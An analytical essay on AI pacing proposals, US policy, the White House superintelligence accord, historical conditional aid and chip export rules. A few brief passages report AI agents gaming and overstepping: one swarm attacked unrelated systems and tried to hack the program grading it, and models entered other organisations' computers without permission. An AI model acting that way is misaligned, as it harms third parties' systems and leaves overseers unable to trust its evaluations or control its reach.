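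Aschenbrenner promised that the leader would give up part of its margin. Amodei instead wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If American companies slow down together while chip controls hold China back, each can keep its place. That makes the plan easier for a leader to accept, but it also makes support for the plan weak evidence that a leader would make a sacrifice. In its 2028 paper a few months earlier, Anthropic had described the task as largely to "avoid squandering our advantage".

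The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed with the essay the day it appeared, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these companies, had publicly opposed slowing down.

OpenAI's conduct that month shows how little such statements prove. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company, some months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. If the newspaper was right, one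 of the world's leading AI companies was warned of a danger and carried on regardless.

Amodei went further in November. He outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He suggested making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

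A wait of that kind would use up some of the American lead if China did not wait too. If China were six months behind and kept up its pace, two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits would use up the whole lead. Eight 90-day waits would use up a 24-month lead. Each wait would reduce the lead by less if companies would have spent part of that time testing anyway.

Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and has taken first steps towards following the five principles voluntarily. Outsiders can confirm that evaluators have arrived, but can hardly measure how far ahead Anthropic would otherwise have been. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports much of the plan, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes does not. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*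 (2026), he objects that the company is racing to superintelligence to set rivals a good example, which it could also do from second place. Amodei accepts that an example set from behind has some effect, but thinks one set from the front has more. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so a company that seeks the lead in order to be careful also adds to the hurry that makes care necessary.

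### What the American government did

In January 2025 Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. The AI Action Plan, released that July as a "roadmap to victory," recommended removing regulations that slowed companies down and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. The plan also proposed research on controlling AI and better federal preparation for AI incidents, but it treated rules for developers mostly as a handicap in the race.

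In May 2026 Trump cancelled a ceremony to sign an order on reviewing frontier models because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Fortune (2026) reported that he signed a version soon afterwards without a ceremony, and that companies' participation was voluntary. This is fairly direct evidence against the promise that a leader will use its lead to take precautions, since Trump treated the lead as a reason to avoid them.

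The government once acted much more forcefully. According to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. These actions had a more immediate effect than any company's statement that year, but like the Mythos restriction, they limited who could use the models, not how fast companies developed new ones.

Within two days of the September call for a slowdown, Trump rejected it and described the people behind it as a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He then said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought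 AI laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but also stressed staying ahead of China (both men's remarks from Reuters, cited in Qi).

Judging by these answers, neither man seems likely to use a lead to slow down. Trump was confident that America was winning and saw no need to, while Johnson feared that America would lose its edge if it stopped. A longer lead might not change either man's mind, since it would reinforce Trump's confidence and Johnson could still say that a moratorium would give it up.

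*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape regulation to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a speed limit could protect whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. But Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for either.

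The proposals have not yet led to a federal law. They met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders want a bill on AI. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that such a bill would have to survive a presidential veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in each house to override.

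### The White House accord

The most official American answer to the safety debate was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of controls, set out in Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text gave no deadlines. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and agreed dates with the companies on 3 December:

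| What companies should have | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
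| An independent board committee that oversees the others | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

By early December none of these dates had arrived, so it was too soon to say whether the companies would keep their promises. Anthropic had already begun working with outside evaluators under its own September promise. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but that no deadline requires the auditor to finish an audit. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, for the board committees, the White House said only that companies "will aim" to hold a meeting.

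The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The signatories left open the possibility of making its measures law later.

The accord does not limit the pace of training or require a wait between generations of models, so companies could meet every date in the table without slowing down. An auditor might find a problem that delays a model, and the board committee is supposed to make sure someone fixes it. The accord could make American AI safer, but it would still be a poor test of whether the United States will give up any of its lead.

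### The charge that caution gives the lead away

Some critics think Amodei's September plan goes much too far. Leavy (2026), a commentator for the British website UnHerd, argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country can win the AI race either by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks the plan threatens both paths.

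Leavy reports that people downloaded China's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Amodei wants inspectors to see how a company builds its models, and he wants the company to be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong. A company cannot withdraw an open-weight model, so strict rules of this kind could prevent American companies from competing with Qwen. That is a real drawback, but China was ahead in open-weight models before Amodei proposed slowing down, so American caution cannot explain its lead.

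The point about superintelligence depends on how long the slowdown lasts and whether China slows too. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was China refusing to slow down. His answer in November, as Mowshowitz summarises it, was that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That answer is plausible for a few waits of 60 to 90 days. It would be much harder to defend if alignment took years longer than expected, because the United States would then have to choose between its lead and the safety that the lead was supposed to provide.

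### Whether the lead or fear produced the caution

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind in September. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither reason was that America's lead had become long enough to allow for caution.

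Fear also seems to have prompted the White House to act. Under the accord, companies should ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links that wording to the companies' own disclosures, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. According to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, Trump had earlier voiced some support for a "kill switch" after it became clear that AI's hacking abilities threatened the financial system.

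The timing fits this explanation better than the idea that a lead produces caution. The United States was ahead throughout 2025, while its government was mostly removing rules. Caution grew in 2026, although Stanford's AI Index for that year, as quoted by Qi, put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%.

A lead may still have made it easier to act on the fear. Anthropic could hold Mythos back with less risk of losing customers to an equally capable rival, and Amodei relies on the American advantage when he argues that there is room for precautions. He also thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too simple to reveal much about the dangers. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. By his reasoning, a leader should keep its lead and slow down only once the models are capable enough for researchers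 to learn from the extra time.

That moment is hard to recognise. If leaders become cautious only after something goes wrong, they will start late, and a company that has just been frightened by its own models may have rivals close behind. A lead would help then if enough of it remained and the people in charge had been frightened too. In September 2026 Amodei was alarmed enough to ask for a slowdown, but Trump, who had more power to impose one, was not.

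## What conditional aid and technology transfer did in the past

A leader in AI would also have to keep its promise to share. Rich countries have made promises of this kind since the 1940s, so there is a long record of what they gave and asked for in return. Amodei and Aschenbrenner take Atoms for Peace as a model, while critics tend to think of the 1980s loans that came with strict conditions.

### What Atoms for Peace shared

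President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. American secrecy had not stopped the Soviet bomb, and Britain and Canada were becoming commercial competitors. Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology and to put part of the American uranium stockpile under a new international agency. In return, countries would accept safeguards, which were inspections and records to make sure nobody diverted the material to weapons.

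According to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by 1962 Washington had helped pay for 26 research reactors abroad, given equipment grants to 19 other countries and trained hundreds of foreign students. It also supplied fuel, including highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Recovery of Highly Enriched Uranium Provided to Foreign Countries* (2004) notes that at first Washington only leased this fuel and required countries to return it after use. But *Disposition of Certain U.S. Exports of High Enriched Uranium* (Horn and Emche, 2015) found that only 7,700 of the roughly 22,600 kilograms exported had come back. Reactors had used up part of the rest, but the original amount would have been enough for hundreds of bombs.

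The programme also served American interests. The US government subsidised enriched fuel for reactors of American design, which outsold foreign ones by two to one. Officials thought this helped security as well as business, because a country that needed American fuel would have to accept American safeguards.

Many poor countries wanted electricity most. The historian Jacob Hamblin points out on the website Rorotoko that the United States offered to share civilian nuclear technology before it had built any civilian nuclear power plants. In *The Wretched Atom* (2021), he argues that Washington steered India, Brazil and Argentina towards radioactive isotopes for farming and medicine. These were by-products of its weapons programme, and a country that used them would not compete for uranium.

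The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history gives a more ordinary reason. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, resisted exporting small power reactors because he feared one might blow up in a country such as Spain and kill thousands of people. The technology was also not ready. By early 1961, even Western Europe, which the US government especially wanted to help, had produced only one proposal for a power plant under a joint programme. Hamblin may be right about the motives, but poor countries would probably have waited for electricity anyway.

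### Why many states say the bargain was not kept

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of Eisenhower's speech, began work in 1957. Its statute required it to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to make sure that its help served no military purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned these two aims into a bargain between states. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and every member promised to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with the needs of developing countries in mind.

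Article IV does not oblige anyone to supply a particular technology. Some countries proposed amendments that would have created such duties, but the negotiators did not adopt them (Goodman 2026, *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*). Goodman, who spent 30 years at the US State Department, thinks suppliers have largely kept the bargain. The IAEA spent $2.5 million on assistance in 1968 and $156 million in 2024, an increase about 50% larger than inflation, population growth and the agency's growing membership can explain. Shared among 150 countries, the 2024 total would be only about $1 million each.

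Many developing countries disagree with Goodman. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of them, objected in its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) to "undue restrictions" on nuclear exports and to export control groups that exclude them. The leading exporters formed the main such group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in response to India's test of a nuclear device in 1974. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using American heavy water. The group's rules go beyond the treaty and are strictest about enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel, because both processes can produce material for bombs.

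In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that supplier countries stop selling uranium enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have it. The suppliers never fully agreed, but the proposal deepened suspicion of them. In *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age*, Nephew and Bowen (2025) want the United States to lead the nuclear trade again, but call the widespread sense that a "cartel" controls access "arguably justified".

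The complaint has little support in the text of the treaty, which does not entitle any country to an enrichment plant, but it is stronger as a complaint about fairness. Countries permanently gave up nuclear weapons, and then a group that most of them did not belong to tightened the rules for nuclear trade. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the group made an exception for India, which had refused to sign the treaty and had built nuclear weapons. The Non-Aligned states still object to nuclear sales to countries outside the treaty. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, the 2026 conference on the treaty was the third in a row to end without agreement, though members were also divided over many other issues.

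The United States found it harder to impose conditions on nuclear cooperation as other suppliers caught up. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed to give up enrichment and plutonium extraction in return for American cooperation, and American officials hoped this would become the "gold standard". Only Taiwan, which depends on the United States for its defence, has accepted similar terms. As Nephew and Bowen explain, a country that wants a reactor can now buy one from Russia or China with more generous loans and fewer demands. A coalition that offered AI on strict terms might likewise lose its bargaining power once its lead shrank.

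The bargain achieved its main purpose. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty has 191 members, and no country has built a bomb while belonging to it. American alliances and pressure explain part of this success, but conditional sharing probably helped too.

### Whether peaceful help spread the bomb

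Some scholars think that Atoms for Peace shared too much. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete one, especially if they faced a military threat. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the odds.

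A supplier also cannot know who will govern the recipient later. The Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Fuhrmann's 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, lists American nuclear aid to Iran from 1957 to 1979 as one case. The United States was helping a friendly Shah, but after the 1979 revolution a hostile government inherited the equipment and the engineers.

Fuhrmann's result is hard to interpret, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to sign civilian nuclear agreements. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to him in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. Kroenig's own research suggests a narrower danger, from transfers of bomb designs and of technology for making bomb material. If most of the risk comes from those transfers, suppliers can share much else fairly safely.

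In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the Dartmouth political scientist Nicholas Miller identified 28 countries that had built or started building power reactors without ever pursuing nuclear weapons. Between 1954 and 2000, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25% for a country without one. If reactors under construction are included, countries with reactors had the higher chance, at 0.51% against 0.20%, but most of that difference disappears once he controls for wealth and industry. These percentages rest on very few cases (the 0.51% represents four new weapons programmes), so the data can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

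Miller argues that power reactors make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. They attract spies and inspectors, and most need imported fuel, which suppliers can cut off. American intelligence underestimated the weapons programme in 15% of its assessments of countries with power reactors finished or under construction, compared with 52% for other countries. Countries seeking weapons also faced American sanctions in 29% of the years when they had such reactors, compared with 9% of the years when they did not.

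Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they count different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a plant. Such a country might gain trained scientists without coming to depend on foreign fuel. If Miller is right about the fuel, dependence on the supplier helped keep the nuclear bargain safe. Critics of lead-then-share plans object to this kind of dependence, so it may be impossible to satisfy them fully without giving up some control over dangerous uses.

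### Aid that served the donor

Donors have often shaped development aid to suit themselves. Tied aid is aid that a country must spend on goods or services from the donor. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official aid statistics, estimates that tying raises the cost of what recipients buy by 15% to 30%. The increase can be larger for food. In *The Development Effectiveness of Food Aid* (2006), the OECD found that shipping food from the donor country cost about 50% more than buying it locally. Free credits that a health ministry could spend only on one American company's servers would also be tied aid, and their real value would depend on what the same computing cost elsewhere.

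Donors also choose recipients partly for political reasons. Alesina and Dollar (2000), in *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?*, compared the aid countries received with their poverty, policies, colonial history and voting at the UN. Political and strategic ties explained how much aid countries received at least as well as need did. An undemocratic former colony received about twice as much as a democratic country that had never been a colony. France favoured its former colonies, Japan favoured countries that voted with it at the UN, and the United States sent about a third of its aid to Egypt and Israel. The Nordic countries gave much more weight to poverty.

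The same study offers some support to defenders of a democratic coalition. When a country became more democratic, its aid rose by about 50% on average, so donors did reward the kind of change Amodei wants to encourage. But a country's need, its political ties to donors and its level of democracy tend to overlap, so Alesina and Dollar could only estimate how much each mattered.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) used a cleaner test. Ten of the Security Council's 15 members serve two-year terms, and many regions take turns, so the timing of a country's term has little to do with how poor it is. While a country was on the council and held a valuable vote, its American aid rose by 59% and its UN aid by 8%. The increases were largest in years when the council was dealing with important crises, and aid fell back almost as soon as the term ended.

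Amodei's 2024 offer to share benefits with countries that support the coalition's strategy has a similar structure. A country that joined early might benefit, but the Security Council study suggests that its share could shrink once its support no longer mattered. The extra money also may not help the population. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010), in *The Pernicious Consequences of UN Security Council Membership*, found that after four years, the economies of elected members were about 3.5% smaller than those of comparable countries. The effect was worst in dictatorships, where leaders could most easily keep the gains for themselves.

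### Structural adjustment

From about 1980, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank lent to indebted countries on condition that they changed their economic policies. The usual demands were smaller budget deficits, a cheaper currency, fewer trade barriers and the sale of state companies. Many of the countries that borrowed under this "structural adjustment" then did badly, above all in Africa and Latin America. But countries mostly went to the IMF because they were already in crisis, so their poor results do not by themselves show that the conditions did harm.

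In *The Effect of IMF Programs on Economic Growth*, Przeworski and Vreeland (2000) tried to remove selection bias by modelling why governments and the IMF signed agreements. They then compared countries that were equally likely to sign, and estimated that a programme reduced growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year while it lasted. This estimate depends on how well they modelled who signs. Countries grew faster after leaving a programme, but no faster than if they had never taken part.

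Barro and Lee (2005), in *IMF Programs: Who Is Chosen and What Are the Effects?*, looked for factors that made loans more likely without directly affecting growth. They found that countries got more IMF loans if they had more citizens on the IMF's staff, or if they voted and traded more with the United States and Western Europe. Using only the differences in lending explained by these connections, they again found that loans reduced growth. This method measures the effect of loans that countries received partly because of their connections, and those loans may have been worse than others.

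Neither study can show whether the conditions themselves caused the harm. Dreher (2006), in *IMF and Economic Growth*, used data from 98 countries to separate the effects of the programme, the money and the borrower's compliance with the conditions. Programmes again reduced growth, but there was weak evidence that they did less harm in countries that complied. This counts somewhat against the critics, because if the conditions were the problem, complying should have made things worse. Bas and Stone (2014), in *Adverse Selection and Growth under IMF Programs*, found that programmes helped growth once they accounted for the countries with the worst prospects being the keenest to join.

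Some conditions had harmful effects that growth figures don't show. Stubbs, Kentikelenis and colleagues (2017) counted the binding conditions that the IMF imposed on 16 West African countries. Each additional condition was associated with a fall of about 0.25% in government health spending per person, so 20 more would correspond to a fall of about 5%.

Perhaps the clearest lesson is that lenders can rarely bring about reform by making loans conditional on it. *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) examined 272 World Bank programmes and found that success depended mainly on domestic politics, such as whether the country had a stable elected government, and hardly at all on how much effort the Bank put in. If the same is true of AI, a coalition that makes access conditional on political reform will mostly reward governments that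 already wanted to reform.

### Vaccines that came late

Covid-19 vaccines are the closest recent case to a lead-then-share plan, because a few countries had a scarce and valuable technology first and promised to share it. In 2020 the World Health Organization and its partners set up COVAX to buy vaccines for everyone. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to vaccinate at least 20% of the people in each participating country.

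Rich countries had already reserved most of the early supply through their own contracts. COVAX's first shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating. COVAX had planned to rely heavily on a manufacturer in India, but in March the Indian government halted most exports to deal with a severe wave of infections at home, and they did not resume until November. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in January 2022, by which time it should have delivered two billion. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by then.

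Many doses also arrived too late to use. UNICEF, which handled deliveries, said that poorer countries had turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mostly because the doses were about to expire. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered almost 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories, which nearly met its target for quantity, but two years late.

Watson and colleagues (2022) modelled the effect of the delay in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*. They estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if every country had reached the 20% target by the end of 2021. COVAX still prevented 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries, according to Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run it.

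COVAX attached no political strings, and the governments that delayed it were putting their own citizens first in an emergency, not trying to dominate anyone. India, a developing democracy, did this just as the United States and European countries did. Lead-then-share plans would face the same problem whenever computing power was scarce. A coalition could reduce it by setting aside a fixed share for other countries in advance. If it promised only what was left over, the amount would depend on how much the leader decided it needed.

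### Programmes that worked

Between 1948 and 1952 the Marshall Plan gave Western Europe about $13 billion, mostly in grants. This was roughly 5% of one year's American output. By 1951 Western Europe's industrial production was more than a third above its pre-war level, although recovery had begun before the money arrived.

The Marshall Plan was highly conditional. DeLong and Eichengreen (1993) called it *History's Most Successful Structural Adjustment Program* because they thought the money was too small to explain the recovery. In their view, the aid mattered more because it helped governments balance their budgets, stabilise their currencies and open their markets. The United States asked the Europeans to draw up a joint recovery plan and let them propose how to divide the aid, so the conditions were partly their own. Western Europe also had skilled workers, working institutions and industries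 to rebuild, which most later borrowers lacked.

PEPFAR, the HIV programme that President George W. Bush started in 2003, worked in much poorer countries. The US government credits it with saving more than 25 million lives. Independent studies are narrower but also show large benefits. *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (Bendavid et al., 2012) found that between 2004 and 2008, adults in African countries where the programme concentrated its efforts had about 16% lower odds of dying in a given year than adults in other African countries, after adjusting for other differences.

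PEPFAR also shows how much particular conditions matter. It began by buying mostly brand-name medicines, but after a rule change, about 89% of the packs it bought in 2008 were generic. Holmes and colleagues (2010) estimated that the switch had saved $323 million over four years. This let the programme treat more people for the same money. Congress required the programme to promote sexual abstinence, a condition that mainly satisfied American politicians. Lo, Lowe and Bendavid (2016) found that more than $1.4 billion of spending on abstinence promotion had made no detectable difference to people's behaviour.

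PEPFAR is vulnerable to interruptions in funding because patients need their medicine every day. In January 2025, the programme was supporting treatment for about 20 million people. President Trump froze most foreign aid that month, even though none of those people's governments had broken an agreement. Clinics in several countries closed or turned people away before waivers restored part of the treatment.

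The Green Revolution gave countries improved crop varieties, which were much harder to take back. From the 1950s and 1960s, research centres in Mexico and the Philippines, funded partly by American foundations, bred wheat and rice that produced far more grain with enough water and fertiliser. Farmers could save seed from one harvest to plant the next year, and scientists in India and elsewhere crossed the new varieties with local ones. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates that such varieties raised yields of food crops in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010, and that a ten-year delay would have left income per person in those countries 17% lower in 2010.

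People still argue about who benefited from the new crops and what harm they did. Farmers with irrigation gained first, African farmers gained much later, and in Punjab the crops helped to drain groundwater. American officials supported the work partly because they hoped better harvests would keep peasants from turning to communism. But when President Lyndon Johnson wanted influence over India in the mid-1960s, he used food shipments, releasing them a month or so at a time to press for changes in farm policy and to discourage criticism of the war in Vietnam. He could not have done the same with seed that Indian farmers had already planted.

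### What made the difference, and whether it was colonial

Whether a condition served the programme's purpose mattered more than whether the programme had conditions at all. The Marshall Plan had many and worked well, while COVAX had almost none and worked badly. Inspections make a reactor safer to share, but tying health aid to a country's UN votes does not improve its clinics. By this standard, Aschenbrenner's requirement that countries accept limits on dangerous uses is easier to defend than Amodei's 2024 requirement that they support the coalition's strategy.

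Recipients also did better when they could keep what they had received. Indian farmers kept their seed, whereas PEPFAR's patients depended on the next American budget. This favors giving countries AI models they can run themselves. But Iran's revolutionary government also kept the Shah's reactor, and India used a reactor meant for peaceful purposes to produce plutonium. A model that diagnoses tuberculosis is probably more like wheat, and one that can break into power stations is more like enriched uranium. A general-purpose model may do both, so the choice is harder for AI than it was for seed or uranium.

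The word "colonial" literally describes part of this history. France gave aid most generously to its former colonies, and Hamblin finds that American officials offered one kind of atomic technology to the white world and a more modest kind to everyone else. IMF lending also let foreign officials influence budgets that a country's own voters could not easily change.

Conditional aid differed from colonial rule, which was imposed by force and took away a people's right to govern itself. Borrowers in the 1980s kept that right, though a government that had run out of foreign currency had little choice but to accept the lenders' terms. Countries that traded their Security Council votes for aid were bargaining, and so was the United Arab Emirates when it accepted American nuclear terms. The largest American aid programme of the 1940s went to Britain, France and other countries that still had empires.

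Patronage is usually a more accurate word. A patron gives real benefits, expects loyalty in return and can stop giving, while the client has some power to bargain, especially if another patron is available. A country offered AI should therefore ask for conditions that are fixed in advance, a share that does not depend on how it votes, and enough capacity of its own to manage if the patron loses interest.

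## How access to AI has been shared so far

Since January 2025 the United States has announced a worldwide system for deciding who may buy advanced AI chips, dropped it, made separate deals with favoured buyers, and then added licence requirements for five more countries. Other governments have therefore had no conditions fixed in advance to rely on. China has meanwhile given away many of its models and sold much of the equipment that goes with them. Neither country has the decisive lead that Aschenbrenner describes, so this record is only indirect evidence of what a leader would share, though it is the best available so far.

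### From tiers to deals

A week before President Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused. All other countries, including Poland and Kenya, would have had a national limit equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years, with more for governments that made a security agreement with Washington. The rule also required licences to export the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. None of the 18 allies was African, as Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* points out, and being a democracy was not enough for a place in the top tier.

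The limit would have constrained ambitious countries more than poor ones. By late 2025 India's national AI programme had more than 38,000 chips, and African countries had far fewer. One advantage of the rule over what followed was that a government could look up what its country was allowed to buy.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from the industry and American partners and allies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The administration promised a replacement, but for the next 18 months exporters could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied.

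The administration made deals with individual countries instead. It reached an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates that same month and signed one with Saudi Arabia in November. Girishankar's *Turning the AI Revolution into Dollar Dominance* describes how Washington then approved sales of leading-edge chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. The Commerce Department allowed each company to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

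Both sides gained from this. The Gulf states got computing power they could use to sell AI services abroad. The United States got new customers, and American technology replaced Chinese alternatives in important Gulf infrastructure, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. CSET acknowledges that neither Gulf partner is a democracy but hopes that safeguards built into the data centres, such as transparency and accountability, can still spread democratic values.

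These terms are closer to Aschenbrenner's wider offer than to Amodei's coalition, because Washington's announced conditions concern security, not political reform. The terms may also depend on loyalty. According to a July 2026 headline listed in MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, the United States relaxed its chip curbs for the UAE "following support in Iran conflict". If the two events were connected, as the headline implies, this was the kind of patronage that the Security Council studies found in foreign aid.

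### Packages for export

The main American offer to other countries is the "full-stack AI export package" in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. It offers willing partners American versions of everything needed to run AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. In *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*, a favourable opinion piece for Fox Business, Ratna writes that American public lenders such as the Export-Import Bank are helping to make the packages affordable, and that local companies can take part.

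A country that accepts gets a working system, perhaps on credit, and pays American companies for it. This is ordinary trade, though it could be worth a great deal to a country with few data centres. Ratna reports that Microsoft has committed about $50 billion to AI infrastructure across the Global South by the end of the decade, and that OpenAI and the chip designer AMD have announced partnerships with India's Tata Group. But Microsoft expects a return on its investment, and its commitment doesn't mean the data centres are already running.

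The Center for Data Innovation supports the exports, but its *The Hard Part Won't Be Exporting US AI* (2025) warns that the packages risk treating other countries as clients instead of partners, and suggesting that Washington values those countries mainly for their usefulness in its rivalry with China.

The Carnegie Endowment noted in July 2025 that the administration had dismantled many of the programmes the United States had used to compete for influence in the Global South. It recommended concentrating government support on a few emerging markets, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya. Sixteen months later, the Commerce Department made it harder to sell chips to two of these four countries.

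### The remote-access rule

Since 2009 American regulators had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian company could therefore import Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese one. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides companies from China or other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 760 H100 chips, a model from 2022. Regulators count linked data centres together towards this limit.

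The rule also covers changes of use after delivery, so a data centre cannot avoid it by signing up Chinese customers later. It gives data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". American conditions therefore apply for as long as a chip is in use. Washington cannot easily take back a chip that is already in Kuala Lumpur, but it can stop the owner from buying more.

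A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers might divert them to China. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for qualifying companies with American headquarters. Microsoft may therefore be able to equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a sale of the same chips to a Brazilian competitor needs one. Even if the only aim is to stop smuggling, this gives Brazilians a reason to rent computing capacity from an American company instead of building their own, and critics object to that dependence.

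In announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said that the United States was committed to promoting worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes (BIS, 2026). Washington can still grant licences under the rule. By early December the rule was less than three weeks old, too new to show how many applications Washington would approve or how long buyers would have to wait.

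### What China offers

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American AI Action Plan. It calls for AI infrastructure in developing countries and for cooperation on open-source models, but does not require anyone to provide either. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the conference where China released the plan. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reported that it would match countries that needed AI with suppliers and help developing countries build their own capacity.

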